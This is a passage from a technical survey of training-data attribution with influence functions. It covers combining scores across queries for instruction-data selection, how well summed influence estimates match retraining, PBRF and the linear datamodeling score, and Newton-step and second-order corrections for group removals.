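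Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, use round-robin selection with scores that measure similarity between texts, not influence. They give each example its best score within each task, then select examples for each task in turn. Selecting for each query in turn would give reading comprehension more than half of the data, because one reading-comprehension benchmark supplies 500 of the 949 queries, while a mathematics benchmark supplies 8. When they averaged the task scores instead, the mathematics scores were so much higher than those for general chat that they dominated the selection, and average performance was 47.9 instead of 50.9. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, also compare round-robin with the maximum rule and find that round-robin tends to do best when the budget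 is small.

Using ranks also stops large scores from dominating. Xu and colleagues rank each robot demonstration twice, by its influence on its own task and by its influence on all the other tasks. They scale both ranks so that the best demonstration is close to 1 and the worst close to 0, then multiply them. A demonstration that scores 0.9 for its own task and 0.1 for the others gets 0.09, while one that scores 0.5 for both gets 0.25. Unlike the maximum, the product penalizes harm to other tasks, but using it can discard a demonstration that is necessary for a difficult task and useless for the others.

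### Balancing seven benchmarks

Dai and colleagues tested several of these rules on the same influence scores, computed with the method of Xia and colleagues. They took 50 queries from each of seven benchmarks covering code, mathematics, logic, general knowledge and instruction following. For fine-tuning, they selected 5%, 10% or 15% of UltraInteract, a large collection of reasoning examples.

The scores differed greatly in size between benchmarks. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had the highest average influence, although UltraInteract contains little data of that kind. The maximum rule therefore chose many examples for their effect on MMLU, but with 10% of the data the model did no better on MMLU than with a random selection (64.7 against 64.9), and it did worse on BBH, a test of logic (62.0 against 65.0).

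Answer length may be part of the explanation. MMLU has the shortest answers, and across six of the seven benchmarks, average influence tended to be higher when the average answer was shorter (a correlation of $-0.77$), even though using cosines should have removed the effect of gradient size. The relationship almost disappeared among individual queries, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

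The method that Dai and colleagues propose, BIDS, first rescales each column of the matrix by subtracting its mean $\mu_j$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

$$\tilde A_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

It then builds the selection $T$ one example at a time. At each step it computes the average rescaled score of the examples chosen so far, separately for each query, and adds the candidate with the largest value of

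$$\max_j\Big(\tilde A_{ij}-\frac1{|T|}\sum_{k\in T}\tilde A_{kj}\Big)$$

In the ten-number example, the standard deviations are 0.8 and 3.2. After rescaling, each 10 scores $-2$ and $+2$ on the two queries, and each 0 scores $+0.5$ and $-0.5$. BIDS picks a 10 first, so the selection's average scores are $-2$ and $+2$. Another 10 would not exceed this average on either query, while a 0 would exceed it by 2.5 on the query at 0, so BIDS picks a 0 second and gets the best pair. Rescaling alone would not have been enough for the mean rule, because each number's two rescaled scores cancel and average zero.

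The formula also has weaknesses. It counts the 0's gain of 2.5 on one query but not its shortfall of 2.5 on the other. Its protection against near-copies also fades as the selection grows. Once the selection holds 10,000 examples, adding another moves the average by about a ten-thousandth of the difference between the new example and the average, so a copy of the latest pick scores almost as high as the original did.

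These are the average scores over the seven benchmarks after fine-tuning Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on the selected data:

| Selection rule | Llama 5% | Llama 10% | Llama 15% | Mistral 5% | Mistral 10% | Mistral 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| Sum over queries | 44.2 | 44.6 | 44.9 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| Maximum over tasks | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 41.8 |
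| Maximum over queries | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 42.0 |
| The same, after rescaling | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 41.0 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 |

BIDS came first or tied for first in every column, and both of its steps seem to contribute. The plain sum, which is the double sum with equal weights, did worse than random selection in five of the six comparisons, so the set with the most total influence was not the best one to train on. Dai and colleagues also found that moving from the maximum over queries to BIDS lowered the highest average influences in the selected set and raised the lowest, while performance improved.

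The margins are small, however, and the averages have no error bars. Much of the gain also comes from a single benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. For Llama with 10% of the data, the IFEval score was 17.8 with random selection and 23.4 with BIDS, and this difference accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in the average. With 15% of the data, the average score on the other six benchmarks was about 0.2 points lower with BIDS than with random selection.

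A comparison with the full data set has the same problem. Llama averaged 47.1 over seven benchmarks after four epochs (passes through the data) on the 15% chosen by BIDS, against 46.7 after four epochs on everything. But the model trained on everything was much better at mathematics (32.3 against 26.9 on the MATH benchmark) and worse at following instructions (17.9 against 23.4). Which model is better depends on what it will be used for, and ranking them by their averages means treating all seven benchmarks as equally important.

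BIDS showed its clearest gain with a more general collection of 270,000 examples, tested on five benchmarks. With 10% of the data, BIDS averaged 44.4, random selection 38.4 and the maximum rule 37.8. Most of the gap between BIDS and the maximum rule came from BBH, where BIDS scored 53.5 and the maximum rule 24.3. Models trained on the maximum rule's selection tended to write "Let's think step by step" and then stop.

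Dai and colleagues also applied the same two steps to scores based on similarity between the model's internal representations. For Llama with 5% of the UltraInteract data, this raised the average from 41.8 to 44.8, slightly above the 44.6 that BIDS reached with influence scores. At least at that budget, the rule for combining queries mattered more than the choice between influence and similarity.

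### Queries that fine-tuning improved and worsened

The weights can also come from the model's behaviour. Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a curated set of worked mathematical solutions, and tested it before and after on the 500 problems of MATH500. They kept two sets of queries, one of problems that the model failed before fine-tuning and solved afterwards, and one of problems that it solved before and failed afterwards. Problems whose outcome did not change got no weight.

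For each training example, Humane and colleagues averaged the influence on the model's own answers separately over the two sets, the newly correct answers and the newly wrong ones. Each average estimates how strongly the example pushes the model toward the answers in that set. Most of the outliers pushed weakly toward the correct answers and strongly toward the wrong ones. To keep a few queries with very large scores from deciding the result, the researchers also ranked the training examples for each query and averaged the ranks. They removed an example only if both its average score and its average rank were bad.

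They tried three ways of pruning the data. One removed the 20% of examples that did least for the correct answers, another removed the 10% that did most for the wrong answers, and a third removed the 10% that met both conditions. These are the shares of problems that the fine-tuned model solved on three mathematics benchmarks and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

| Training data | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | GPQA |
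| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both conditions, 90% kept | 81.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% | 16.5% |
| Least helpful removed, 80% kept | 79.2% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 15.0% |
| Most harmful removed, 90% kept | 78.8% | 8.0% | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| Random 90% | 78.4% | 8.7% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| All of LIMO | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 12.0% |
| No fine-tuning | 59.6% | 5.0% | 7.8% | 29.7% |

Using both sets of queries worked better than using either alone, but the advantage over random pruning was at most 2.7 points in mathematics. Each figure comes from a single training run, and random pruning also did better than training on the full data set. When Humane and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on the same selections, no pruning rule was consistently best.

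They also tried keeping only half of the data. To choose that half, they squared the two averages while keeping their signs, divided each by its spread, and subtracted the second from the first. Squaring gives extreme scores more weight, whereas the ranks were meant to give them less. The selected half beat a random half on GSM8K (79.8% against 78.0%) and AMC23 (9.7% against 8.8%), and did about as well on OlympiadBench.

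On GPQA the random half did better, with 21.3% against 16.5%. Every version of the fine-tuning made the model worse at GPQA. The queries came only from mathematics, so GPQA had no column in the matrix, and the scores did not account for this decline.

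## How accurate is the plain sum, and what is it checked against?

For logistic regression, adding up single-point influences ranks groups of training examples in nearly the right order, but the estimated sizes of their effects are often far off. For neural networks, researchers have compared the sum with full retraining, with the PBRF (the modified training problem anchored to the trained model) and with average results on many random subsets of the data. The same scores can match one of these references very well and another poorly.

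### Retraining logistic regression without the group

The most direct test is to delete a group, retrain, and compare the change in the target with the estimate. Koh and colleagues did this for thousands of groups, using logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. Such a model has a single best solution, so any difference after retraining comes from the missing data. Their five datasets covered hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about whether a chemical causes a disease. The training sets had 1,800 to 55,000 examples.

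They tried to make the estimate fail by choosing groups whose removal should change the model a lot. They built groups in seven ways:

- examples with similar values of one randomly chosen feature
- examples from a cluster with similar features
- examples from a cluster with similar gradients
- random examples from one class
- random examples from the whole training set
- examples with a large positive influence on the loss of a chosen test example
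- examples with a large negative influence on that loss

Each of the first five methods gave 100 groups. The last two, repeated for six test examples, gave another 1,200. That makes 1,700 groups per dataset, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. (The digits had slightly fewer, because no single digit makes up much more than 10% of the data.)

For each dataset, Koh and colleagues compared the estimated and actual effects on a test example's prediction, on its loss, and on the loss of the removed examples. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, although the absolute and relative errors were often large. The correlations are high partly because the groups differ so much. Removing a quarter of the data, chosen for its positive influence, will usually have a larger effect than removing a random 0.25%, so those two groups are easy to rank correctly.

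The estimates usually had the right sign but were too small, except for groups with a negative influence on a test loss, meaning groups whose removal should lower it. The ten numbers from earlier (eight 0s and two 10s) show how this can happen. Removing both 10s moves the mean from 2 to 0, more than the estimated shift of 1.6. The loss for the query at 10 rises by 18, against an estimate of 12.8. But the loss for the query at 0 falls by only 2, against an estimate of 3.2, because the loss flattens near its minimum.

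Koh and colleagues note that one can reduce this error by using influence to estimate the new parameters, then computing the loss at those parameters. In the example, the estimated mean is 0.4, which gives changes of $+14.08$ and $-1.92$. The second is now nearly right, but the first is still too small because the estimated shift is too small.

### Right order, wrong size

Spearman's rank correlation ignores size completely. If every estimate were a tenth of the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. A measure that does take size into account is

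$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared deviations of the actual effects from their mean}}$$

$R^2$ equals 1 only if every estimate is exact, and it is negative if the estimates do worse than guessing the mean effect for every group. For the four removals in the first table about the ten numbers, the estimates are in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1, but $R^2$ is 0.92.

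Which measure matters depends on the decision. Someone with time to inspect only one of twenty data sources just needs to know which has the largest effect, but someone deciding whether a source does enough harm to justify retraining also needs to know how large its effect is.

### Why the estimate is usually too small

Koh and colleagues split the influence estimate's error into two parts: the difference between the estimate and a Newton step, and the difference between the Newton step and full retraining. The Newton step recomputes the Hessian without the group. On their data it was usually close to the retrained result, so most of the error came from holding the Hessian fixed.

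They could bound this error when the target is the loss on the removed examples. Let $I$ be the influence estimate, $\sigma$ the largest curvature from the data and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Leaving aside terms that involve third derivatives, the Newton estimate lies between $I$ and

$$\left(1+\frac{3\sigma}{2\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda^2}\right)I$$

On a graph of actual effects against estimates, all groups then lie in a cone between a line of slope 1 and a steeper line. The estimate is therefore never too large, and if the cone is narrow, ranking the groups by their estimates also gives roughly the right order.

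The two duplicate points from earlier reach the upper edge. In that example, $\sigma=2$ and $\lambda=0.1$, so the steeper line has a slope of $1+30+200=231$. Removing both points raises their total loss from 0.002 to 1. The influence estimate is 0.0043, about 1/231 of the actual increase.

The experiments used weak penalties, so the theoretical cones were very wide, yet the groups lay close to a tight curve inside them. The theory therefore explains why the estimates are too small much better than why they rank the groups so well. Strengthening the penalty raised the correlations, as the theory predicts.

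Predictions on test examples have no such cone in general, and Koh and colleagues constructed two datasets to show how the influence estimate can fail. In one, they picked the pairs of training points for which influence and the Newton step shift the parameters in the most different directions. They then solved for a test point on which the two estimates were nearly uncorrelated.

The other dataset has only four distinct points, each repeated many times, and every group consists of copies of one point. Here the estimate is always too small in magnitude, by a factor that differs from point to point, so it can also rank groups in the wrong order. The two duplicates, for instance, have a summed score of $-0.045$ and an actual effect of $-0.952$. An example with a score of $-0.06$ and many similar examples in the training set would rank above them, although its actual effect is only about $-0.06$.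 Koh and colleagues left open why the estimate works so much better on real datasets.

### Labelling functions and crowdworkers

They also tried the method on groups that arise naturally. In the chemical and disease data, the training labels came from 28 *labelling functions*, simple rules that either label a sentence or abstain. Each rule's group was the sentences it had labelled. The estimated effects of these groups on test loss had a rank correlation of 1 with the effects measured by retraining.

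Rules that labelled more sentences had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. This is at least partly because each rule gives only positive or only negative labels, so removing one that labels many sentences changes the balance between the classes, which helps the model on one class and hurts it on the other.

The other case was MultiNLI, which has 392,702 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence agrees with the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each group was the examples written by one of 380 crowdworkers, and the rank correlations with retraining were between 0.77 and 0.86. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence. Workers who improved the model on fiction and face-to-face conversation tended to make it worse on travel writing and government documents, or the reverse, so much of a worker's effect cancels out in their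 total influence.

Koh and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the most prolific crowdworker, who wrote 35,000 examples. In the main text, they report that retraining without these examples made test performance worse, but in the appendix they report that the worker had lowered performance on many genres. Their model was also weak, with 50.4% accuracy on a three-way choice, so these findings about crowdworkers may not apply to better models.

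### What retraining a neural network changes

Retraining is a less clear reference for a neural network, because the result can change for reasons unrelated to the missing data. Bae and colleagues separated three of these:

- A network has many good solutions. Retraining from a random start can reach a different one from retraining that starts at the trained model, which is closer to what an influence function describes.
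- Damping keeps the estimated parameters near the trained ones, while ordinary retraining has no such restriction.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Retraining for longer then changes the model even if no data is missing.

Two further differences are approximation errors. The influence function replaces a curve with a straight line, and its solver may only approximate the inverse curvature matrix. In networks trained on images, text and tabular data, the three listed differences were larger than these two errors.

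The PBRF builds the three differences into the reference. For a group $S$ removed from $n$ examples, it is the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{v=1}^{n}D_v(\theta)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}L(z_i,\theta)\;+\;\frac\lambda2\,\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $D_v$ is the *Bregman divergence* between the model's new and original outputs on example $v$. It is the loss at the new output minus a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the original output. For half the squared error, it is half the squared distance between the two outputs. The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to the original ones, the second raises the loss on the removed group, and the third keeps the parameters close to the trained ones. If no group is removed, the solution is the trained model itself, even if its training stopped early.

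Suppose training on the ten numbers had stopped at an estimate of 3 instead of 2. Retraining to the end without the two 10s gives 0, a change of $-3$, but more training on the full data would have lowered the estimate by 1 anyway. With no damping, the PBRF gives 1.25, a change of $-1.75$, and the influence estimate of the change is $-1.4$. If training had reached 2, the PBRF would have matched retraining exactly.

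Bae and colleagues deleted single training images at random from a subset of MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, and compared the influence estimates of the change in test loss with three references. These are the rank correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
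| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The researchers made only 20 deletions per network, so the individual figures are rough, but the difference between the first and last columns is clear. Influence estimates had almost no relation to the results of retraining from scratch.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining from scratch, and that these estimates are still useful, for instance for finding mislabelled examples. Grosse and colleagues adopted the same interpretation for language models. But agreement with the PBRF shows only that the linear approximation and the solver are accurate. It does not show that training a new model without the data would produce the predicted change, and choosing training data usually means training a new model. The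 linear approximation also gets worse for groups. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the data from a multilayer perceptron's training set, the linearization error and the gap between the two kinds of retraining both rose sharply.

### The plain sum against a group PBRF

Choi and colleagues tested the additive estimate against the PBRF for whole groups. For each setting they drew 100 random groups of equal size and estimated the effect of removing each one on the losses of about 100 test examples. These are the medians over the test examples:

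| Model and data | Share removed | Rank correlation | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 10% | 0.988 | 0.901 |
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 30% | 0.984 | 0.862 |
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 1% | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 10% | 0.997 | 0.978 |
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 30% | 0.992 | 0.921 |
| ResNet9, CIFAR-10 photographs | 1% | 0.986 | 0.891 |

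As groups grow, the plain sum ranks the effects of removing them almost as well, but its estimates of the sizes of those effects get steadily worse. For ResNet9, $R^2$ is below 0.9 with only 1% of the data removed.

The errors tended to be larger for groups whose members had more varied scores. With 1% of the data removed, the median rank correlation between Bregman information (half the variance of the members' scores) and the squared error was 0.87 for logistic regression, 0.70 for the perceptron and 0.53 for ResNet9. The correlation fell below 0.15 for all three when half the data was removed, so the spread of the scores helps predict large errors only for small groups.

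### The linear datamodeling score

A third way to judge the sum goes back to retraining from scratch but averages out the randomness. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) is the main measure that Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, use to compare attribution methods. They compute it in four steps:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half of the examples.
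2. Train several models on each subset, with different random starts and data orders, and average their results on a query.
3. Predict the result for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results over the 100 subsets, and average it over many queries.

Unlike the PBRF, the LDS tests whether sums of scores predict the results of ordinary training. It is a rank correlation, so it doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. It also takes a lot of compute, as Bae and colleagues trained between 5 and 100 models per subset, or 500 to 10,000 models for each task.

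Scores on this test can be far below the correlations for logistic regression. TracIn, which adds up products of training and query gradients from several points during training, scored 0.20 on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. TRAK, which is related to influence functions but randomly compresses the gradients, scored 0.08 with one trained model and 0.26 with ten. Averaging over models also helped influence functions considerably, since one network's scores partly reflect chance variation in its training.

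A low LDS can come partly from noise in the reference rather than errors in the attribution scores. Bae and colleagues trained more models on each subset and found that several methods then had a higher LDS, because the averages the methods had to predict were less noisy. Two papers that train different numbers of models per subset may therefore report different LDS values for equally good methods.

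All methods did much worse when each subset left out only one example, because the effect of one example is usually smaller than the random variation between runs. Suppose a test loss varies by about 0.05 from run to run, and removing one example changes it by 0.001. Getting the standard error of the difference down to the size of the effect would take about 5,000 runs with the example and 5,000 without it. If removing a group changes the loss by 0.1, eight runs with the group and eight without it reduce the standard error to a quarter of the effect. So for neural networks, a group's effect can be easier to measure than a single example's, although the theory behind the estimate is better suited to single examples.

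### Unfinished training and training in stages

Bae and colleagues also propose SOURCE, a method that does not assume training has reached a minimum. It builds on *unrolled differentiation*, which follows an example's effect through the training run. Each time the example appears, it moves the parameters slightly. Later steps shrink this displacement quickly in directions where the loss is steep, and hardly at all where the loss is flat. Following the displacement exactly requires storing the parameters at every step.

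SOURCE instead divides the run into a few segments, usually three, and uses the average gradient and curvature in each. With one segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, it replaces the influence function's factor of $1/\sigma$, for a direction with curvature $\sigma$, with

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

Suppose training runs for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. In a steep direction with $\sigma=1$, both factors are about 1. In a flat direction with $\sigma=0.001$, the influence function's factor is 1,000 but the new factor is about 10, because 100 steps are not enough to move the parameters any further. Damping with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)=0.1$ has a similar effect, so the damping constant reflects how long training lasted.

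SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task when all methods used a single training run, and on every task except CIFAR-10 when scores were averaged over ten runs. Its advantage was clearest in settings where influence functions lack a sound basis. When a model was trained for only three passes through data with many wrong labels, SOURCE did best and influence functions did worse than TracIn. SOURCE also did well when Bae and colleagues trained a network on one dataset and then on another, and asked which examples from the first stage affected the final model. The researchers had to pool the two datasets to test influence functions, which cannot separate the stages.

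With six saved models, SOURCE takes about six times as much compute as influence functions. It makes each example's score more accurate, but a group's score is still the sum of its examples' scores, so it does not capture interactions between them.

### When the average over runs is not enough

The LDS treats variation between runs as noise and averages it away, but that variation sometimes matters. Suppose removing either of two examples raises a test loss by 0.01 on average. For the first example, the loss rises by close to 0.01 in every pair of runs. For the second, it rises by 0.11 in half the pairs and falls by 0.09 in the rest. A developer who will train only one model can rely on the average for the first example but not for the second.

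*f-INE* (2025) addresses this problem by defining influence through a hypothesis test on the distribution of results over training runs. In its experiments, scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK change considerably when only the order of the training data changes, while its own scores are much more consistent. Consistent scores are not necessarily accurate, since a method that always gave the same score would be perfectly consistent.

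Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, aim to predict how the distribution of a model's outputs depends on its training data. Their method can find examples that change this distribution drastically while leaving its mean almost the same. They also show that influence functions are a limit of unrolled differentiation, without assuming that the loss is convex. This gives a justification for using influence functions on neural networks that does not depend on the PBRF.

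Even using a distribution over runs assumes that removing examples leaves the rest of the data unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers learners whose behaviour affects the data they receive later. Removing one early experience can change everything such a learner collects afterwards, so retraining on the recorded data without that experience would miss part of the effect. The paper recommends deciding which quantity to estimate before judging any approximation to it.

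### Why random groups are an easy test

The LDS and the tests by Choi and colleagues both use random groups, which avoid most cases where a plain sum fails. A random tenth of a large dataset contains about a tenth of the curvature in every well-covered direction. Removing it makes all the estimates too small by a factor of about 1.1, which does not change their order. Removing a group of similar examples can eliminate nearly all the curvature in one direction and leave the others unchanged.

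Random groups also rarely contain a complete set of duplicates. If the model learns something from ten near-copies, removing a random half of the data takes out all ten about once in 1,000 draws, so a test with 100 subsets will probably not include that case. If a random tenth is removed, the chance is one in ten billion.

The differences between random groups may also come largely from a few unusual examples. Choi and colleagues split each random group of 6,000 digits into two clusters of examples with similar gradients. In the one group whose clusters they describe in detail, the smaller cluster had three members. Across all groups, leaving the smaller cluster out of the sum lowered the median $R^2$ from 0.978 to 0.630. A sum can be accurate for a group with a few strong examples as long as those examples do not overlap.

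Bae and colleagues ran one test on groups chosen by score rather than at random. For each of 100 correctly classified test examples, they removed the training examples with the highest scores, retrained, and checked whether the model now misclassified the test example. Removing the examples chosen by SOURCE flipped more predictions than removing those chosen by the other methods. This shows that the scores can be used to find influential groups, but not that their sums accurately estimate the size of a group's effect or that the groups found were the most influential of their size.

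Of these studies, only the one by Koh and colleagues compared the estimated and actual effects of many coherent groups. It used logistic regression, and its results are encouraging for such models. For neural networks, the high correlations in the group tests come from random groups and a reference that stays close to the trained model.

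## How can the estimate of the model's shift be improved?

A group's influence estimate is an estimated shift in the parameters multiplied by the slope of the target. Four corrections improve the estimate of the shift by accounting for the curvature lost when the group is removed, which the plain sum of individual influences ignores. They differ in how much of this curvature they capture and how much computation they need.

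### The Newton step

Let $g_i$ and $H_i$ be the gradient and the Hessian of example $i$'s loss at the trained parameters $\hat\theta$. The gradients of the full training set sum to zero there, so removing a group $S$ leaves a loss with gradient $-\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}g_i$. The Hessian of that remaining loss is $H_{-S}=H-\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}H_i$. Near $\hat\theta$ the remaining loss looks like a parabola with this slope and curvature, and the Newton step goes straight to the bottom of the parabola:

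$$\Delta_{\text{Newton}}=\frac1n\,H_{-S}^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i$$

The influence estimate of the shift, $\Delta_{\text{inf}}=\frac1n H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i$, differs only in its matrix, $H$, which still includes the group's curvature. It is the step to the bottom of a parabola that has the right slope but keeps that extra curvature.

In linear regression, the loss on the remaining examples is exactly quadratic, so the Newton step gives the same answer as retraining. For the two duplicate points from earlier, both give $-0.952$, while the influence estimate is $-0.045$.

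In other models the curvature also changes as the parameters move, and a single step misses this. Suppose the training data are ten yes/no labels, two yes and eight no, and the model's only parameter is the log-odds of a yes (the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no). This is a logistic regression without features. The fitted probability is 0.2, each label contributes $0.2\times0.8=0.16$ to the curvature, and the gradient for a yes is $0.2-1=-0.8$. These are the estimates for removing one yes:

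| Estimate | Calculation | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | $-0.8/1.6$ | −0.5 |
| One Newton step | $-0.8/1.44$ | −0.556 |
| Two Newton steps | slope and curvature recomputed after the first | −0.686 |
| Retraining | $\ln(1/8)-\ln(2/8)$ | −0.693 |

The first Newton step falls short because the curvature per label drops from 0.16 to about 0.10 as the probability moves from 0.2 to 0.11. More steps would reduce the error, but each needs another pass over the remaining data, and repeating them amounts to retraining. The error is larger when both yes labels are removed, because the best log-odds is then minus infinity and a single Newton step lowers the log-odds by only $1.25$.

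Rubinstein and Hopkins trace the method to the statistician Daryl Pregibon, who observed in 1981 that it was remarkably accurate at estimating the effect of deleting one observation from a logistic regression. Koh and colleagues later found that its estimates for groups were also usually close to the results of retraining.

The obstacle is cost. Influence functions need only one linear system per target, whichever group leaves. The Newton step needs a new system for every group, because $H_{-S}$ depends on who has left, and the members' separate steps do not add up to the group's step. This makes it practical for checking a few dozen candidate groups in a small model but not for searching through millions of them. (Each solution does give the whole parameter shift, so it serves any number of targets.)

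### Keeping the total weight constant

Basu and colleagues keep the original Hessian and add a second term to the influence function's series. They also change what happens to the other examples while the group's weight shrinks. In the standard derivation the other weights stay the same, so the total weight falls. Basu and colleagues give each member of the group the weight $1+\varepsilon$ and every other example the weight

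$$1-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\varepsilon$$

where $p$ is the group's share of the data. The total is then always $n$. Setting $\varepsilon=-1$ removes the group and raises each remaining weight to $1/(1-p)$. If two of ten examples leave, for instance, the other eight go from a weight of 1 to 1.25.

The retrained model is the same under either scheme, since multiplying a loss by a constant does not move its minimum. But the path from the old model to the new one is different, and so are the terms of the series. Write the best parameters as $\hat\theta+\varepsilon\theta_1+\varepsilon^2\theta_2+\dots$, substitute this into the condition that the gradient is zero, and collect the terms with the same power of $\varepsilon$. If the third derivatives of the loss are small enough to ignore, this gives

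$$\theta_1=-\frac{1}{1-p}\,\frac1n H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i,\qquad \theta_2=\frac{p}{1-p}\big(I-H^{-1}\bar H_S\big)\theta_1$$

where $\bar H_S$ is the average Hessian of the group's members. The bracket compares the group's curvature with that of the whole training set, and it is zero if the two are the same.

For a removal the estimated shift is $-\theta_1+\theta_2$. Anyone implementing the method should watch the signs here. The paper's main theorem adds the two terms, which is the estimate for $\varepsilon=+1$, a doubling of the group's weight. The formula that the paper later uses to choose influential groups has the signs for removal. In terms of the plain influence shift, the removal estimate is

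$$\frac{1}{1-p}\Big[I+\frac{p}{1-p}\big(H^{-1}\bar H_S-I\big)\Big]\Delta_{\text{inf}}$$

For the ten numbers (eight 0s and two 10s), every example has the same curvature, so only the factor $1/(1-p)$ remains. This factor makes the influence estimate exact, as shown earlier.

When the group's average curvature in some direction is $a$ times that of the full data, the Newton step multiplies the influence estimate in that direction by $1/(1-pa)$. The second-order estimate keeps the first two terms of this factor's expansion around $a=1$. If the group is a tenth of the data ($p=0.1$) and has five times the full data's average curvature in that direction ($a=5$), the Newton step doubles the influence estimate, while the second-order formula multiplies it by 1.6.

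The expansion can also make the estimate much worse. If the group is half the data and its loss has no curvature in some direction, the influence estimate for that direction needs no correction, but the second-order formula reduces it to zero. If the group is larger than half, the formula reverses the estimate's sign. Large random groups avoid this problem because their curvature is close to that of the full dataset.

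The second-order formula also handles duplicates poorly. Suppose the two identical points belong to a large dataset whose other examples do not affect their slope. Then $p$ is nearly zero but $pa$ is $2/2.1$, so the formula multiplies the influence estimate by 1.95, giving $-0.089$, whereas the Newton step multiplies the influence estimate by 21.

The second-order estimate takes modestly more computation than the first-order one. After solving a system for $H^{-1}\sum g_i$, one multiplies the result by the group's Hessians and solves a second system with the same $H$. In Basu and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the second-order estimate took 28.2 seconds per group on average, compared with 16.7 seconds for the first-order estimate.

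They compared both estimates with the results of retraining for logistic regression, mostly on a test example that the model had misclassified. They measured agreement by the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the estimates and actual effects lie on a rising straight line. When half of the MNIST training data was removed at random, the second-order estimate raised the correlation by more than 55%. When more than 36% was removed, the improvement was almost always above 40%, though it did not grow steadily with the size of the group. The improvement was slight for small random groups. For groups drawn from a single class, the correlation improved by at least 15% at every size, probably because the curvature of such groups differs more from that of the rest of the data.

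Multiplying all the estimates by the same number does not change their correlation with the true effects, so the factor $1/(1-p)$ cannot explain a better correlation among groups of equal size. The improvement must come from the term that compares curvatures. For the same reason, the correlations do not show whether the estimates have the right size. On a synthetic dataset with 10,000 points and five features, however, plots showed that the second-order estimates were close to the true effects even with 60% of the data removed.

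Neither estimate reliably predicted the result of retraining a neural network. Basu and colleagues trained a fairly simple network with two hidden layers on MNIST and removed between 10% and 50% of the data. Both estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining, although the second-order estimate did marginally better. Some of the disagreement may come from retraining itself, which also changes a network for reasons unrelated to the missing data.

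### Adding up single-example Newton steps

Rescaled influence functions keep the convenience of a sum. Rubinstein and Hopkins compute a Newton step for removing each example on its own, then add the steps:

$$\Delta_{\text{resc}}=\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}H_{-i}^{-1}g_i$$

This looks as if it needs a new matrix inverse for each training example. But in linear and logistic regression, removing an example changes the Hessian so simply that the new step is the old one divided by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage. For logistic regression with features $x_i$ and predicted probability $\hat y_i$,

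$$h_i=\frac1n\,\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$$

Computing it takes one more product with $H^{-1}$ per example. After that, scoring a group takes no more computation than before. The extra running time was negligible in Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiments.

For the two duplicates, the rescaled estimate is $-0.087$, far from the true $-0.952$. The reason is easiest to see from the model's prediction errors. In linear regression an example's gradient is its error (prediction minus observed value) times its features. All three estimates of the slope change can then take the same form, twice an error divided by the full curvature of 2.1, but each uses the error of a different model:

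| Estimate | Training data of the model | Its error on a copy | Estimated change in slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | both copies | −0.048 | −0.045 |
| Rescaled influence | the other copy only | −0.091 | −0.087 |
| Newton step | neither copy | −1 | −0.952 |

Dividing the model's error on an example by $1-h_i$ gives the error the model would have made if that example alone had been left out of training. When the example appears twice, this error stays small if only one copy is removed, because the other still determines nearly the same slope. The error becomes large only when both copies are removed. A rescaled score cannot reflect this, because it is fixed before the group is chosen and so is the same whether or not the other copy is removed.

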